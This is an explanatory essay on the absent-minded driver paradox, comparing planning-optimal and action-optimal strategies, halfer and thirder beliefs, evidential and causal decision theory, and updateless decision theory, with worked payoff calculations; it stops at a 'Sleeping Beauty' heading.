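The result depends on how the agent's memory works. In the standard model, information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, so if the driver at the second intersection thinks he may be at the first, he also thinks at the first that he may be at the second. Real forgetting need not be symmetrical. Piccione and Rubinstein mention someone who would recognise the first intersection but who, at the second, could not tell which of the two it was. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the requirement of separate groups and constructs a problem in which a planning-optimal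 strategy is not action-optimal.

### Two agents instead of one driver

Gilboa gets to 2/3 by replacing the driver with two agents who want the same outcome. They are equally likely to be called on first, neither knows the order, and neither controls what the other does. This makes the problem an ordinary game without absentmindedness.

Let one agent continue with probability p and the other with probability q. If the agent using p moves first, the expected payoff is 4p − 3pq. If the agent using q moves first, it is 4q − 3pq. The average of the two is 2p + 2q − 3pq, whose slope in p is 2 − 3q. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only his own. The only equilibrium in which both agents use the same probability is at 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3, the same as for the plan made at the bar.

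Ordinary updating also gives the thirder's belief in this game. An agent who is second in line acts only if the other one continued, so being called on is evidence that he is first. The odds are 1 to q, so his chance of being first is 1/(1 + q). It isn't obvious that this argument applies to the original driver, who was certain all along that he would come to an intersection. Each of Gilboa's agents might never have been called on, so he learns something when he is.

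The game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. When the agent who continues is called on, he knows he is first, because the other would have ended the trip, and continuing gets them both home. The agent who exits is equally likely to be first or second, so exiting is worth an average of 2 to him, against 1 for continuing. Neither gains by changing his action, so this is an equilibrium, and its payoff of 2 is well above 4/3.

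The driver cannot carry this out, because he cannot tell at an intersection which of the two agents he is supposed to be. Tossing a fair coin would not help, since a toss at each intersection is just p = 1/2, and a single toss at the bar gives him the same role at both. Gilboa therefore has to rule out the better equilibrium by requiring symmetry. Piccione and Rubinstein object that his game by itself allows an agent to believe that his twin behaves differently. The reason to require symmetry is that both agents are one man with one way of reasoning, a fact that is not part of the game. That shared reasoning correlates their choices, which makes the problem Newcomb-like. Gilboa uses this correlation to select an answer, but his formulation does not let either agent consider it when weighing his options.

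### What a later self can find out

Battigalli takes a position between the views that the agent controls only one action and that the agent controls everything from now on. He argues for it with a case of forgetting that involves no absentmindedness.

An agent can stop at once and take 3, or play on. If she plays on, she holds 2 and sees a chance event turn out left or right, with equal probability. She can then keep her 2 or stake it on a guess about the event, but she will have forgotten the outcome by the time she guesses. A correct guess is worth 5 if the event was left and 6 if it was right, and a wrong guess leaves her with nothing. Her best plan, worth 4 on average, is to play on, keep the 2 after left, stake it after right, and always guess right.

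Suppose the event turns out left. She would now like to stake her 2 and guess left for 5, so her plan is not time-consistent on Piccione and Rubinstein's definition. Battigalli finds this hard to make sense of, because the agent cannot carry out the change. When she has to guess, she will remember the plan but not the event, so she will assume she followed the plan, infer that the event was right, guess accordingly and lose everything. If she foresees this, she keeps her 2, as planned.

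Under Battigalli's rule, an agent who reconsiders can change her action on this visit and her actions at information sets that her original plan would never have reached. She can change the latter because arriving at such a set shows her later self that the plan has changed. At any other information set, her later self has no such sign and follows the original plan. A plan is *constrained time-consistent* if an agent with this much control never has a reason to change it. Under perfect recall, this is equivalent to ordinary time consistency.

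Battigalli proves that every planning-optimal strategy is constrained time-consistent, but his own example shows that some worse strategies are too. If the agent had instead planned to stake her 2 after left, keep it after right, and always guess left, she would find no reason to change, although that plan is worth only 3.5. The extra control does sometimes help. If an agent knows that she is at the start of a problem and could end it there, a plan to end it is constrained time-consistent only if it is the best plan, because the plan would not have taken her anywhere beyond that point.

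The driver has a single information set, and every strategy reaches it, so reaching it can't reveal a change of plan. For him, Battigalli's requirement therefore reduces to the test of Aumann, Hart and Perry. Battigalli is less committed to this approach than they are. He thinks that treating a departure as confined to one visit fits the way game theorists usually model departures, but he does not claim that other approaches are fruitless.

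### Stable strategies that are not the best

An agent with perfect recall can check a strategy one action at a time, because if no change to a single action improves the strategy, no larger change will either. For a forgetful agent, passing the test of changing the action at only one visit doesn't guarantee that a strategy is optimal. The planning-optimal strategy always passes, but other strategies may too.

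Aumann, Hart and Perry give an example themselves. The numbers appear in a post by the blogger dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, who uses them against the view. A road has three intersections that the driver cannot tell apart. The exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in order, and driving past all three pays 2. At the start, continuing with probability p has an expected payoff of

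7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The best plan is p = 0, which takes the first exit for a certain 7. This plan is action-optimal. A driver who always exits knows he is at the first intersection, where exiting gets him 7 and continuing would get him 0 at the second exit. But p = 1/2 is also action-optimal. With that strategy, his chances of being at the first, second and third intersections are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Exiting now is worth 4/7 × 7 + 2/7 × 0 + 1/7 × 22 = 50/7, and continuing now is worth the same, 4/7 × 6 + 2/7 × 12 + 1/7 × 2 = 50/7. A third strategy, p = 7/30, is action-optimal as well.

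| Action-optimal strategy | Expected payoff at the start | Expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 7 | 7 |
| p = 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| p = 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

The strategy p = 7/30 is an especially poor one on the list. It is a local minimum of the payoff curve, so a driver who planned to use it would do better with a slightly higher or lower p. It passes the test because the curve is flat at that point, and checking one visit at a time does not distinguish a minimum from a maximum.

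Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that a driver at an intersection should not choose p = 1/2, even though it seems to be worth more there than the 7 he gets from the plan. Their reason is that, because he is absentminded, he can coordinate his actions only at the bar, before he sets out, and there he picks p = 0. On the road he is like a player in a coordination game with several equilibria, who cannot pick one by himself.

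dadadarren finds this ad hoc. Even separate people might well settle on the equilibrium that pays them all the most. And if the plan always passes the test and the driver always goes with the plan, the calculation at the intersection plays no part in his decision.

The advantage of 1/2 is weaker than it looks, because 50/7 is the value for a driver who has been using 1/2 all along and so may already be past the first intersection. The commenter JBlack makes roughly this point in reply to dadadarren. A driver who follows the best plan knows that he is at the first intersection. If he tosses a fair coin there and exits at any later intersection as planned, he averages 3.5. If he could switch to 1/2 for the whole road, he would average 6.5. Both are less than 7, and he is never in a position to trade 7 for 50/7.

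dadadarren's other complaint is harder to meet, though perhaps Aumann, Hart and Perry need not meet it. They set out to show that the driver has no reason to abandon the best plan, and for that it is enough that the plan passes. They do need the planning stage to do the choosing. A driver who set out without a plan, or with a bad one such as p = 1/2, gets no help from action-optimality in finding p = 0, because at each visit he would correctly conclude that he cannot gain by changing this one action.

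### Evidence about the other visit

Piccione and Rubinstein's question remains: why should a change the driver makes now be no evidence about what he will do on the next identical occasion? The question is more pressing because the test compares the driver's strategy, which by definition must use the same probability at every visit, with departures that use different probabilities at different visits. Piccione and Rubinstein note that only the strategy he ends up with has to use the same probability throughout. The driver therefore concludes that 2/3 is best by comparing it with courses of action he could never have planned.

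Aumann, Hart and Perry assume that the same reasoning holds at both intersections, so they can hardly deny that a change in the driver's choice at one would be evidence about his choice at the other. They can still give the usual causal reply that his choice here does not control the other one. If he decides to use a fair coin here, he may infer that he uses one at the other intersection too, but his decision does not make him do so, just as one twin's silence does not make the other keep silent. This reply seems right about an intersection he has already passed.

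If an intersection is still ahead, whether the driver's present decision controls his action there depends on whether that decision lasts until he arrives, as it does when he can replace the program. Piccione and Rubinstein say Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that one can imagine scenarios in which their premises do not hold. Piccione and Rubinstein call the premises possible and even plausible, but they reject the claim that a decision tree with one information set around two intersections must always be read using those premises.

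The premise about control looks correct for the driver as the story describes him. But it concerns only what his choice causes, so a driver who thinks he should also consider what his choice indicates can accept the premise and still calculate differently.

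## The view that each choice is made for every visit

A driver who reasons evidentially treats his choice of p as information about the whole trip, so he compares values of p as if he were choosing for every intersection he reaches. He can still agree that his toss at one intersection doesn't affect what happened at an earlier one.

The driver without coins, who had no stable choice before, shows the appeal of this view. If he learns that he is going to exit, he must be at the first intersection, and he gets 0. If he learns that he is going to continue, he continues at both intersections and gets 1, wherever he is now. Continuing is better, and it still looks better after he has decided on it. His earlier reasoning went in circles because he judged exiting by a belief about his position that made sense only if he was going to continue.

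With coins, he also needs to know how likely each outcome is for each value of p. If he gets these probabilities by thirding, he chooses the wrong coin.

### The wrong answer from thirding

Using p for the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4 − 3p from the second, and thirding weights these by 1 and p. The driver's expected payoff is therefore

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

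The slope is zero when 8 − 12p − 6p² = 0, so the peak is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At that value the driver expects about 1.67, compared with 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3. But at the start of the trip, the expected payoff from p = 0.53 is only about 1.275, less than the plan's 4/3.

*Lost memories and useless coins* traces this formula to the appendix of *Remarks on the absentminded driver* and presents it as a correction to Piccione and Rubinstein, who kept the driver's chance of being at the first intersection fixed at 3/5. An evidential driver can't keep it fixed, because learning that he is choosing a low p should make him more confident that he has not passed an intersection yet. When his belief varies with p in this way, the best p rises from 1/3 to 0.53, which is closer to the planned value but still different from it.

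Schwarz points out that someone could charge such a driver for switching coins. At the bar, the driver would pay to swap a fair coin for the 2/3 coin, which is worth 1/12 more to him there. At an intersection, he would pay again to swap back, because the fair coin then seems to be worth 1/15 more than the 2/3 coin.

His mistake is to average by thirding, which counts each trip once for every intersection on it. A trip that ends at home or the motel is therefore counted twice, and one that ends in the disastrous area only once. With p = 2/3, one trip in three ends in the disastrous area, but only one in five of the intersections he reaches is on such a trip. He therefore puts his risk of disaster at 1/5 and exits too readily.

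Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver needs these weights because he credits his present choice with only one toss. The evidential driver already credits his choice with both tosses when he considers a longer trip. If he also doubles the weight of that trip, he counts it one time too many.

### Keeping the probabilities of whole trips

The remedy is to replace the rule for belief with Z-consistency, or *double halving*, which divides each trip's original probability equally among its intersections. Every trip reaches at least one intersection, so arriving at one doesn't rule out any trip.

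| Present intersection | End of the trip | Probability | With p = 2/3 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Disastrous area | 1 − p | 1/3 | 0 |
| First | Home | p(1 − p)/2 | 1/9 | 4 |
| Second | Home | p(1 − p)/2 | 1/9 | 4 |
| First | Motel | p²/2 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Second | Motel | p²/2 | 2/9 | 1 |

The two lines for home add up to p(1 − p), and the two for the motel add up to p². The driver's expected payoff at an intersection is therefore

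0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

This is the curve he used at the bar, so he again chooses p = 2/3 and expects 4/3. He would get the same answer if he divided each trip's probability between its intersections in any other proportion, as long as the shares added up to the trip's original probability.

This correction has two parts, and the second is easy to miss. By the table, the driver's chance of being at the first intersection is 1 − p/2. If he is there, his chance of continuing is p/(2 − p), which is lower than p. For the 2/3 coin it is 1/2. Schwarz makes both corrections in his 2008 draft and gets back to 4p − 3p². If the driver makes only the first, he uses the old calculation and weights 4p − 3p² by 1 − p/2 and 4 − 3p by p/2. The result peaks at about p = 0.58, where he expects about 1.59, so he still departs from the plan.

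An evidential driver who uses double halving can also rank every coin, so he prefers a fair coin to one that lands on "continue" nine times in ten. Aumann, Hart and Perry's test could not be used to choose between the two coins. On their road with three intersections, he picks the best strategy, p = 0, without having planned anything at the bar.

### What Schwarz kept and what he changed

The 2008 draft is subtitled "no paradox for halfers", a reference to the dispute about Sleeping Beauty. In that puzzle, researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking. When she wakes, halfers give heads a probability of 1/2 and thirders give it 1/3. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox comes from the thirders' answer, so a driver who thinks as halfers do can keep ordinary decision theory.

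Schwarz also wanted causal decision theory to agree. If only the evidential calculation went wrong, he remarks, the driver's case would be a decisive argument for causal decision theory that didn't depend on intuitions about Newcomb's problem. He thought that was too good to be true. At the end of the draft he suggests why a driver who follows causal decision theory might also use one value of p throughout. The driver's belief about which coin he picks at *any* intersection covers the present one, so he can't hold it fixed while he considers picking a different coin here. He is also certain that his choices match, so he should ignore every possibility in which they differ. Schwarz compares this to a Newcomb problem with a perfectly reliable predictor, in which he thinks taking one box is arguably rational, but his notes in the draft show that he was unsure about the comparison.

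Schwarz got a different result when he worked through the causal case in a blog post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*. He sets the payoff for home at 1 and the other two at 0, so the best plan is to toss a fair coin at each intersection, which is worth 1/4. A causal driver who uses double halving and expects to follow this plan gives a probability of 3/8 to being at the first intersection with a next toss that would take him home, so continuing for certain now is worth 3/8. (The post gives 1/2, which is an arithmetical slip.) That is better than tossing the coin. But once the driver has decided to continue for certain, he expects to end up at the motel, and every other choice looks better. Schwarz finds that no coin is a stable choice, so being able to randomise does not help this driver settle on what to do.

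The published paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, keeps the connection with Sleeping Beauty but drops the idea that halving solves the problem under either theory of choice. Schwarz uses the differences between the four combinations to draw lessons about how to formulate causal decision theory.

Schwarz has remained a halfer. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he says that halving is the most plausible answer if rationality places genuine constraints on how beliefs develop over time, and that thirding follows if it does not. The evidential solution for the driver therefore depends on disputed views about both belief and choice.

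### Matching the belief to the decision rule

Briggs (2009) argues that the two disputes should be settled together, so that evidential decision theorists are halfers and causal decision theorists are thirders. The argument is in a chapter of Briggs's doctoral thesis, *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. Briggs published the chapter separately in 2010 as *Putting a Value on Beauty*.

Suppose someone offers a forgetful agent the same bet at every visit. Suppose also that one possible course of events has probability P and contains n visits, and that the agent gains x at each, where x is negative for a loss. Before anything happens, that course of events contributes P × n × x to the expected value of always accepting, so n should enter the calculation exactly once.

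An evidential agent treats accepting now as a sign that she accepts at all n visits, so she counts a total of nx. If she is a halfer, she multiplies this by P, which gives the right contribution. A causal agent counts only the x that she wins or loses by accepting now. If she is a thirder, she has already multiplied P by n in forming her belief, so she accepts the same bets as the evidential halfer. An evidential thirder multiplies by n twice, and a causal halfer does not multiply by n at all.

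For a bet on a fair coin, with one visit after heads and two after tails, the stake on tails should therefore count twice as much as the stake on heads. The table shows how much the stake on tails counts for each kind of agent, and the results for the driver.

| Decision rule | Rule for belief | Weight of tails relative to heads | Driver with coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Thirding | 4 | Chooses about 0.53 |
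| Evidential | Double halving | 2 | Chooses 2/3 |
| Causal | Thirding | 2 | Only 2/3 is stable |
| Causal | Double halving | 1 | Nothing is stable |

Suppose the bet loses 3 on heads and wins 1 on tails. If Beauty always accepts, she loses 3 on heads and wins 2 in total on tails, for an average loss of 0.5. An evidential thirder accepts anyway, because she values accepting at 1/3 × (−3) + 2/3 × 2 = 1/3.

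Briggs's proof about bets assumes that accepting a bet gives the agent no evidence about the event she is betting on. This holds for Beauty's coin, but the driver's choice of p is evidence about whether his trip has one intersection or two, so the proof doesn't cover him. The direct calculations show that the recommended pairings still work for him, though they are no longer equivalent. In Briggs's setting, the evidential halfer and the causal thirder accept exactly the same bets. In the driver's problem, the evidential halfer can rank all values of p, while the causal thirder can only check whether a given value is stable.

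### Whether the other choice belongs in the calculation

The causal objection, that the driver's present choice does not determine his choice at the other intersection, is clearest if he is at the second intersection. He has safely passed the first exit, and the one in front of him leads home. The evidential driver who has no coin to toss refuses to take it because exiting would be evidence that he is at the first intersection. But his next action has no effect on which intersection he is at.

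The evidential theorist can reply that the driver has no way to act on being at the second intersection, because he would have had the same thought at the first. If that thought made him exit, he would have exited there and never reached the second. The causal theorist can agree that this shows what kind of driver it is good to be, but still deny that it bears on what is best for him to do now. The two theorists disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem.

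When the driver has coins, an evidential halfer and a causal thirder who keeps to his plan both average 4/3, so their payoffs don't decide between them. Without coins, the evidential driver continues and gets 1. The causal driver can do as well if he carries out the plan he made at the bar, but his reasoning at the intersection doesn't support doing so. This seems to me the best reason for taking the evidential view of the driver seriously, although a causal theorist may reply that some decisions have no stable answer.

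### Learning which intersection it is

Suppose the driver is about to toss the 2/3 coin when a sign tells him that he is at the first intersection. By the earlier table, he gave a probability of 2/3 to being there, and 1/3 to being there and continuing. If he updates in the ordinary way, he should now give a probability of 1/2 to the coin landing on "continue". This is odd, since he knows that the coin is biased and hasn't tossed it yet. The philosopher David Lewis accepted a similar result for Beauty. On his version of halving, she should raise her probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, the day of her first waking.

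Double halving avoids this. The driver goes back to the probabilities of whole trips and rules out only the trips that don't fit what he has learned. Every trip includes the first intersection, so he rules out none and gives "continue" its usual chance of 2/3. For the same reason, Beauty gives heads 1/2 when she wakes and 1/2 again after learning the day, which is where the name comes from. The drawback is that the driver breaks *conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning from evidence, because he does not adopt the probability he had already assigned on the supposition that he was at the first intersection.

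Briggs replies that conditionalization is not suited to beliefs about one's own position. Someone who is certain that it is noon and then sees the clock change to 12:01 has learned something she had ruled out, so she has no earlier conditional probability to adopt. She therefore needs some other rule, but the reply is less convincing for the driver, who had not ruled out being at the first intersection.

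Even before the driver sees a sign, halving leads him to give only 3/8 to the proposition that the present toss lands on "continue", although the coin is fair. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis* shows that thirders face a similar difficulty. They give the present toss its proper chance of 1/2, but they give 2/3 to the proposition that the toss at the first intersection lands on "continue". The present toss can land on "continue" only if the first toss does, but the first can land on "continue" when the present one doesn't. So anyone who thinks he may be at the second intersection must give the two propositions different probabilities, and at least one of these must differ from the known chance.

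Briggs also objects that irrelevant details can change a halfer's beliefs dramatically, while a thirder's stay the same. Suppose that a halfer driver notices a passing car at each intersection, and that each car is equally likely to be red or blue, whatever colour he saw before. If he sees a red car, he can rule out every trip with no red car, which removes half of the one-intersection trips but only a quarter of the longer ones. With p = 2/3, his probability of ending in the disastrous area falls from 1/3 to 1/4, as it would have if the car had been blue.

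This can make the evidential solution fail. If the driver thinks he would pick the same p after seeing a blue car, he should evaluate p as his choice for both colours. His expected payoff is then 3(4p − 3p²)/(2 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.58, so seeing a car's colour leads him to depart from the plan. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that evidential reasoners who treat a choice as evidence about such "symmetric" situations are open to sure losses, whether they are halfers or thirders.

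### More than one information set

The driver can keep to the plan by treating his choice after a red car as a choice for red cars only. If he expects to use 2/3 after a blue car, 2/3 is again best after a red one. Tewolde and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of a stable strategy for evidential agents who use double halving. The agent assumes that a new choice will apply at every visit to the current information set, and that she will follow her original strategy at all other information sets.

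The restriction is hard to justify on evidential grounds alone, because someone who reasons in the same way after seeing either colour does seem to learn something about one choice from the other. An agent who accepts the restriction can also get stuck. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the expected payoff is 5lrx + r(1 − x), where l and r are the probabilities of going left and right at an information set that the agent may visit twice, and x is the probability of choosing the first of two actions at another information set. If she always goes right and never chooses the first action, she gets 1. Changing x alone would lower her payoff, and so would changing only l and r. She would get 1.25 by going left half the time and right the other half and always choosing the first action, but she would have to change her choices at both information sets together.

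## The view that the driver should carry out the plan

The simplest view of the driver's problem is that he should keep comparing complete plans after he has set out. At an intersection he should do whatever the best plan from the start prescribes, whether he remembers this plan or works it out again. An agent who compares complete plans can't miss an improvement that requires changes at two information sets at once.

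Defenders of this view argue that reaching an intersection gives the driver no reason to revise his plan. He expected to reach one when he made the plan, and he chose the coin for that situation. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that he should commit himself to the plan, but they think a driver on the road still has a reasonable argument against it. Defenders reply that he shouldn't start a new calculation on the road at all.

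That reply assumes that an agent's separate acts should add up to an optimal plan. In the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds this principle highly implausible in general. It can fail when an agent wants different things at different times, and it becomes doubtful when her beliefs change in odd ways. He gives the absent-minded driver as an example of such changes, so a defender of the plan can't take the principle for granted here.

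### Wei Dai's program

Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* applies *updateless decision theory* (UDT) to the problem. An agent following UDT makes an *updateless choice*, meaning it picks the policy that looks best from the starting point, without first updating on where it is. A policy is a rule for what to do after each observation the agent might make.

Wei Dai writes the driver's situation as a short program. The driver's way of choosing is a function, S, which takes a random input and returns either "exit" or "continue". The program first runs S on one random input for the first intersection. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise the program runs S on another random input for the second intersection, and the payoff is 4 for "exit" and 1 for "continue". The random inputs serve as the coin tosses. S receives no other input, so its output cannot depend on whether it is running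 for the first or second time.

The agent now looks for the rule from inputs to outputs that gives the highest average payoff over all possible pairs of i and j. If each input can be 1, 2 or 3, there are nine equally likely pairs, and the agent can compare the rules by counting.

| Inputs on which S returns "exit" | Pairs ending in the disastrous area | Pairs ending at home | Pairs ending at the motel | Average payoff |
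|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| Two | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best rule exits on one input in three, no matter which, and this is again the plan p = 2/3. To model a driver without coins, Wei Dai removes i and j from the program. S must then return the same action both times, and the best action is "continue".

This calculation doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. The driver would need that probability if he were choosing the output of a single run of S without knowing which run it was. But he is choosing the function, and the program runs the same function at both intersections. He also averages over complete trips, so he counts each trip once however many intersections it includes.

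This avoids the circle in which the driver's belief and his choice depend on each other. A comment in *Explanations for Less Wrong articles that you didn’t understand*, a LessWrong discussion thread, describes the same difficulty for a program that copies itself. The copies share an information set, and a copy's probability of being at a certain point may depend on the action it is about to take. An updateless agent chooses the policy first and can then work out how often that policy leads to each point, as one commenter on Wei Dai's post recommends.

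Yudkowsky goes further in his Arbital entry. He writes that it would be strange if the reasonable answer differed from the optimal policy, and strange even if the driver needed separate reasoning to reach the same answer. He adds that simplicity is a virtue in a theory of rational choice, though not the only one. The claim about separate reasoning seems too strong, because an agent with perfect recall can find the best plan by checking one action at a time, and nobody finds that strange. The puzzle is why the two methods give different answers when the agent forgets.

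### Comparison with action-optimality

Wei Dai agrees with Aumann, Hart and Perry that the driver should use p = 2/3 but disagrees with them about how the driver should arrive at it. Wei Dai's main complaint is that action-optimality is more complicated than planning and achieves less.

An inferior strategy can be action-optimal, as happens on the road with three intersections, where recomputing the plan gives the best strategy. If the driver in the standard problem has no coin to flip and so can't randomize, no strategy is action-optimal, but the best plan is still to continue.

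The difference matters most for a driver who set out without a plan, since action-optimality does not help him find one. Wei Dai would tell him to do the planning calculation on the road, where he knows everything he would have known at the bar.

Wei Dai asks why three eminent game theorists did not simply recommend carrying out the plan. One guess is that the probability of being at the first intersection seems intuitively relevant. Another is that they were thinking of human beings, who might find such a rule alien, rather than an artificial agent that could rewrite itself to follow any decision theory. In the comments, Carl Shulman suggests that decision theorists were used to cases in which rational agents do badly and would want to commit themselves in advance, so one more would not have seemed a reason to redefine rationality.

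A more charitable explanation is that Piccione and Rubinstein had given an argument for leaving the plan, and recomputing the plan does not show which step of that argument is wrong. Aumann, Hart and Perry tried to find the faulty step. Wei Dai replies in the comments that the real problem is harder than finding the error. It is to find a general method of deciding that makes the right choices and, if possible, also makes sense of what the agent should believe.

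### Plans that use evidence

Despite the name, an "updateless" agent can respond to what it sees, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. For example, in the same comments, Silas Barta imagined a driver who gets a fallible hint about which intersection he is at. Barta concluded that the driver should ignore the hint if it is right less than about 52 per cent of the time.

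Wei Dai answered with an example in which a roll of dice at the start of the trip determines which hints the driver sees. He sees "first" at both intersections with probability 0.49, "second" at both with probability 0.49, and the correct hint at each with probability 0.02. The best plan is to continue with probability 0.681 after "first" and 0.653 after "second". Its expected payoff is 1.3339, slightly more than the 1.3333 he gets by ignoring the hints.

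The gain is larger if the hints are correct at both intersections with probability 0.2 and the two misleading patterns have probability 0.4 each. A driver who always follows the hint gets 1.2 on average, which is less than he would get by ignoring it. The best plan is to continue with probability 0.89 after "first" and 0.44 after "second", which is worth 1.42.

Someone who compares plans can't do worse by having a hint, because one of the plans is to ignore it. An irrelevant observation can't mislead him either. The colour of a passing car distorted the evidential halfer's calculation, but the planner's best expected payoff is still 4/3, and he achieves it by using the 2/3 coin whichever colour he sees.

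### Changed evaluations

Unlike Wei Dai, Wlodek Rabinowicz lets the driver make a new evaluation on the road, and he argues in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* that this leads to no serious dynamic inconsistency. His diagnosis resembles Aumann, Hart and Perry's in many respects, though his analysis is somewhat different.

This position is easier to reconcile with ordinary beliefs than Wei Dai's, because the driver may still ask where he is and how his trip is likely to end. But it leaves more to explain, because switching to p = 1/3 looks better on the driver's new figures, and a defender of the plan has to say why he should not act on them.

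### Reconsidering once and remembering it

In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), Joseph Halpern defines several kinds of time consistency. Under one of them, *gt-consistency*, an agent who reviews its strategy at an information set assumes that it is there for the first time. The driver is then certain that he is at the first intersection, so he keeps to the planned probability of 2/3. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern identifies a class of problems, including the driver's, in which a strategy is gt-consistent exactly when it is optimal.

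Piccione and Rubinstein found this assumption hard to make sense of, but Halpern and Pass (2022) give a reason for it in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. If the driver reconsiders whenever he reaches an intersection, he first does so at the first one, and he makes any change he is inclined to make there. The assumption is still false whenever he is at the second intersection, so it works better as a rule for when to revise a plan than as a belief.

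Halpern's other point is about what an agent knows of its own strategy. His *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* illustrates it with a problem from Piccione and Rubinstein that resembles Battigalli's. The agent sees a chance event turn out left or right, with equal probability. It can then stop and take 2, or go on, forget the outcome and guess it. A correct guess wins 3 after left and 4 after right, while a wrong guess loses 6 after left and 2 after right. The best plan, worth 3 on average, is to stop after left, go on after right, and always guess "right".

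After left, he would like to change his strategy so that he goes on and guesses left, which pays 3 instead of 2. This works only if he remembers the switch, but then he can infer from his new strategy that the event was left. He would guess correctly every time and average 3.5, as he would with a perfect memory. So an agent who can switch and remember switching has not really forgotten the event, and the tree's two guessing points should not be in one information set.

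Halpern and Pass apply the same idea to the driver, in a problem much like Rubinstein's exercise about the sleeping employer. At each intersection the driver has a small chance of being able to change his strategy, once, and remember the change. As that chance shrinks towards zero, his best plan approaches the one in the exercise, with p = 2/3 ordinarily and p = 1/3 if the opportunity comes. While the chance is small but positive, he ordinarily continues with probability slightly above 2/3, to make up for the extra exits after a change.

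### Commitments the agent need not have made

Philosophers have defended carrying out plans on grounds that don't depend on forgetting. In his 1994 article *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier argued that an agent may rationally carry out a plan if she expects to do at least as well as she would have done had she never adopted it. On his view, she does not compare carrying out the plan with dropping it now.

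The driver without coins plans to continue, but when he reaches an intersection, exiting seems better. Under Gauthier's test, he asks what his trip would have been worth without the plan. If he would otherwise have been a driver who exits, he would have taken the first exit and got 0, so he has reason to carry on. The test is for deciding when to keep a plan, not which plan to adopt. Under the same test, a driver with coins who had carelessly planned to continue for certain would also have reason to carry on.

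Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) comes closer to updateless choice. Meacham considers agents who do badly because they can't bind themselves in advance, and proposes that an agent should act on the strategy she would initially have wanted to bind herself to, even if she never made a commitment. The proposal therefore applies to the driver who left the bar without a plan, and its advice to him is the same as Wei Dai's.

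### Objections and replies

Following the plan settles how the driver should act, but not how confident he should be that he is at the first intersection. Wei Dai concedes in the comments that updateless choice works but makes no use of this probability, so it isn't very satisfying as an account of belief. The driver could settle on p = 2/3 and then form his belief by either thirding or double halving. If someone offers him bets on the road, he can include their payoffs in the calculation and choose a betting policy along with p, so he can decide which bets to accept without deciding how confident to be.

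The view also needs a starting point from which to compare plans, but Gilboa's version of the problem has no planning stage. One reply is that a hypothetical starting point is enough. Gilboa's two agents can each ask which shared rule would do best on average, given that either may come first, and they arrive at 2/3. The driver's starting point is clear because the description of the road contains everything he needs to know. But outside such stories, someone who has never planned for her situation must decide how much of what she knows to set aside, and different starting points can favour different policies.

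Recomputing a plan can be worse than remembering it. Halpern and Pass change the guessing problem so that a correct guess pays 3 and a wrong one costs 6, whichever way the event turns out. Two plans are now tied for best, each worth 2.5. The agent can stop after left and otherwise guess "right", or stop after right and otherwise guess "left". If he goes on under one plan and later recomputes the other, he guesses wrongly and loses 6. Halpern and Pass remark that a prudent agent might stop every time and take 2. The agent can also avoid the loss by remembering his plan or by always breaking ties the same way, as a deterministic program would but a person who chooses on a whim would not.

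A harder objection concerns information that really is new. The driver's hints pose no problem for this view, because the best plan includes acting on them. In other cases, new information makes a sacrifice required by the best plan seem pointless by the time the agent has to make it. The usual example is Vladimir Nesov's 2009 thought experiment, counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100.

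Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. A critic can answer that the agent now knows the coin landed tails and that she will get nothing for her money. Defenders reply that she would have wanted to be someone who pays, but the two sides disagree about whether that gives her a reason to pay now.

The driver's case supports the updateless view less here than it may seem to. The argument for keeping to his plan was that he had learned nothing he didn't expect to learn. That isn't true of someone who has just seen a coin land tails, so one can consistently carry out the plan on the highway and refuse to pay the predictor.

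The driver at the bar can choose for both intersections because he wants the same thing at each. Two people with different aims have no common average payoff to maximise, so neither can plan for both, and each must plan around what the other will do. Halpern and Pass extend advance planning to such games. Each player commits to a strategy before the game begins, and that strategy must remain a best reply even in parts of the game that the players don't expect to reach. Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, as long as players may randomise both at the start and along the way.

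But an equilibrium may be a poor outcome for everyone in it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both twins to defect. An updateless agent who is certain that both twins run the same function can choose for both, as the driver does for his two intersections, and cooperate. If the twins are only similar, it is much less clear what she is choosing.

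## What to believe about where one is, and which bets follow

A driver who simply carries out his plan never needs to know how likely he is to be at the first intersection. On the other views, he needs that probability, and it can change what he does. Philosophers have mostly debated this kind of probability through Sleeping Beauty, a problem in which the agent also forgets but makes no choice that affects whether she is woken again.

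### Sleeping Beauty

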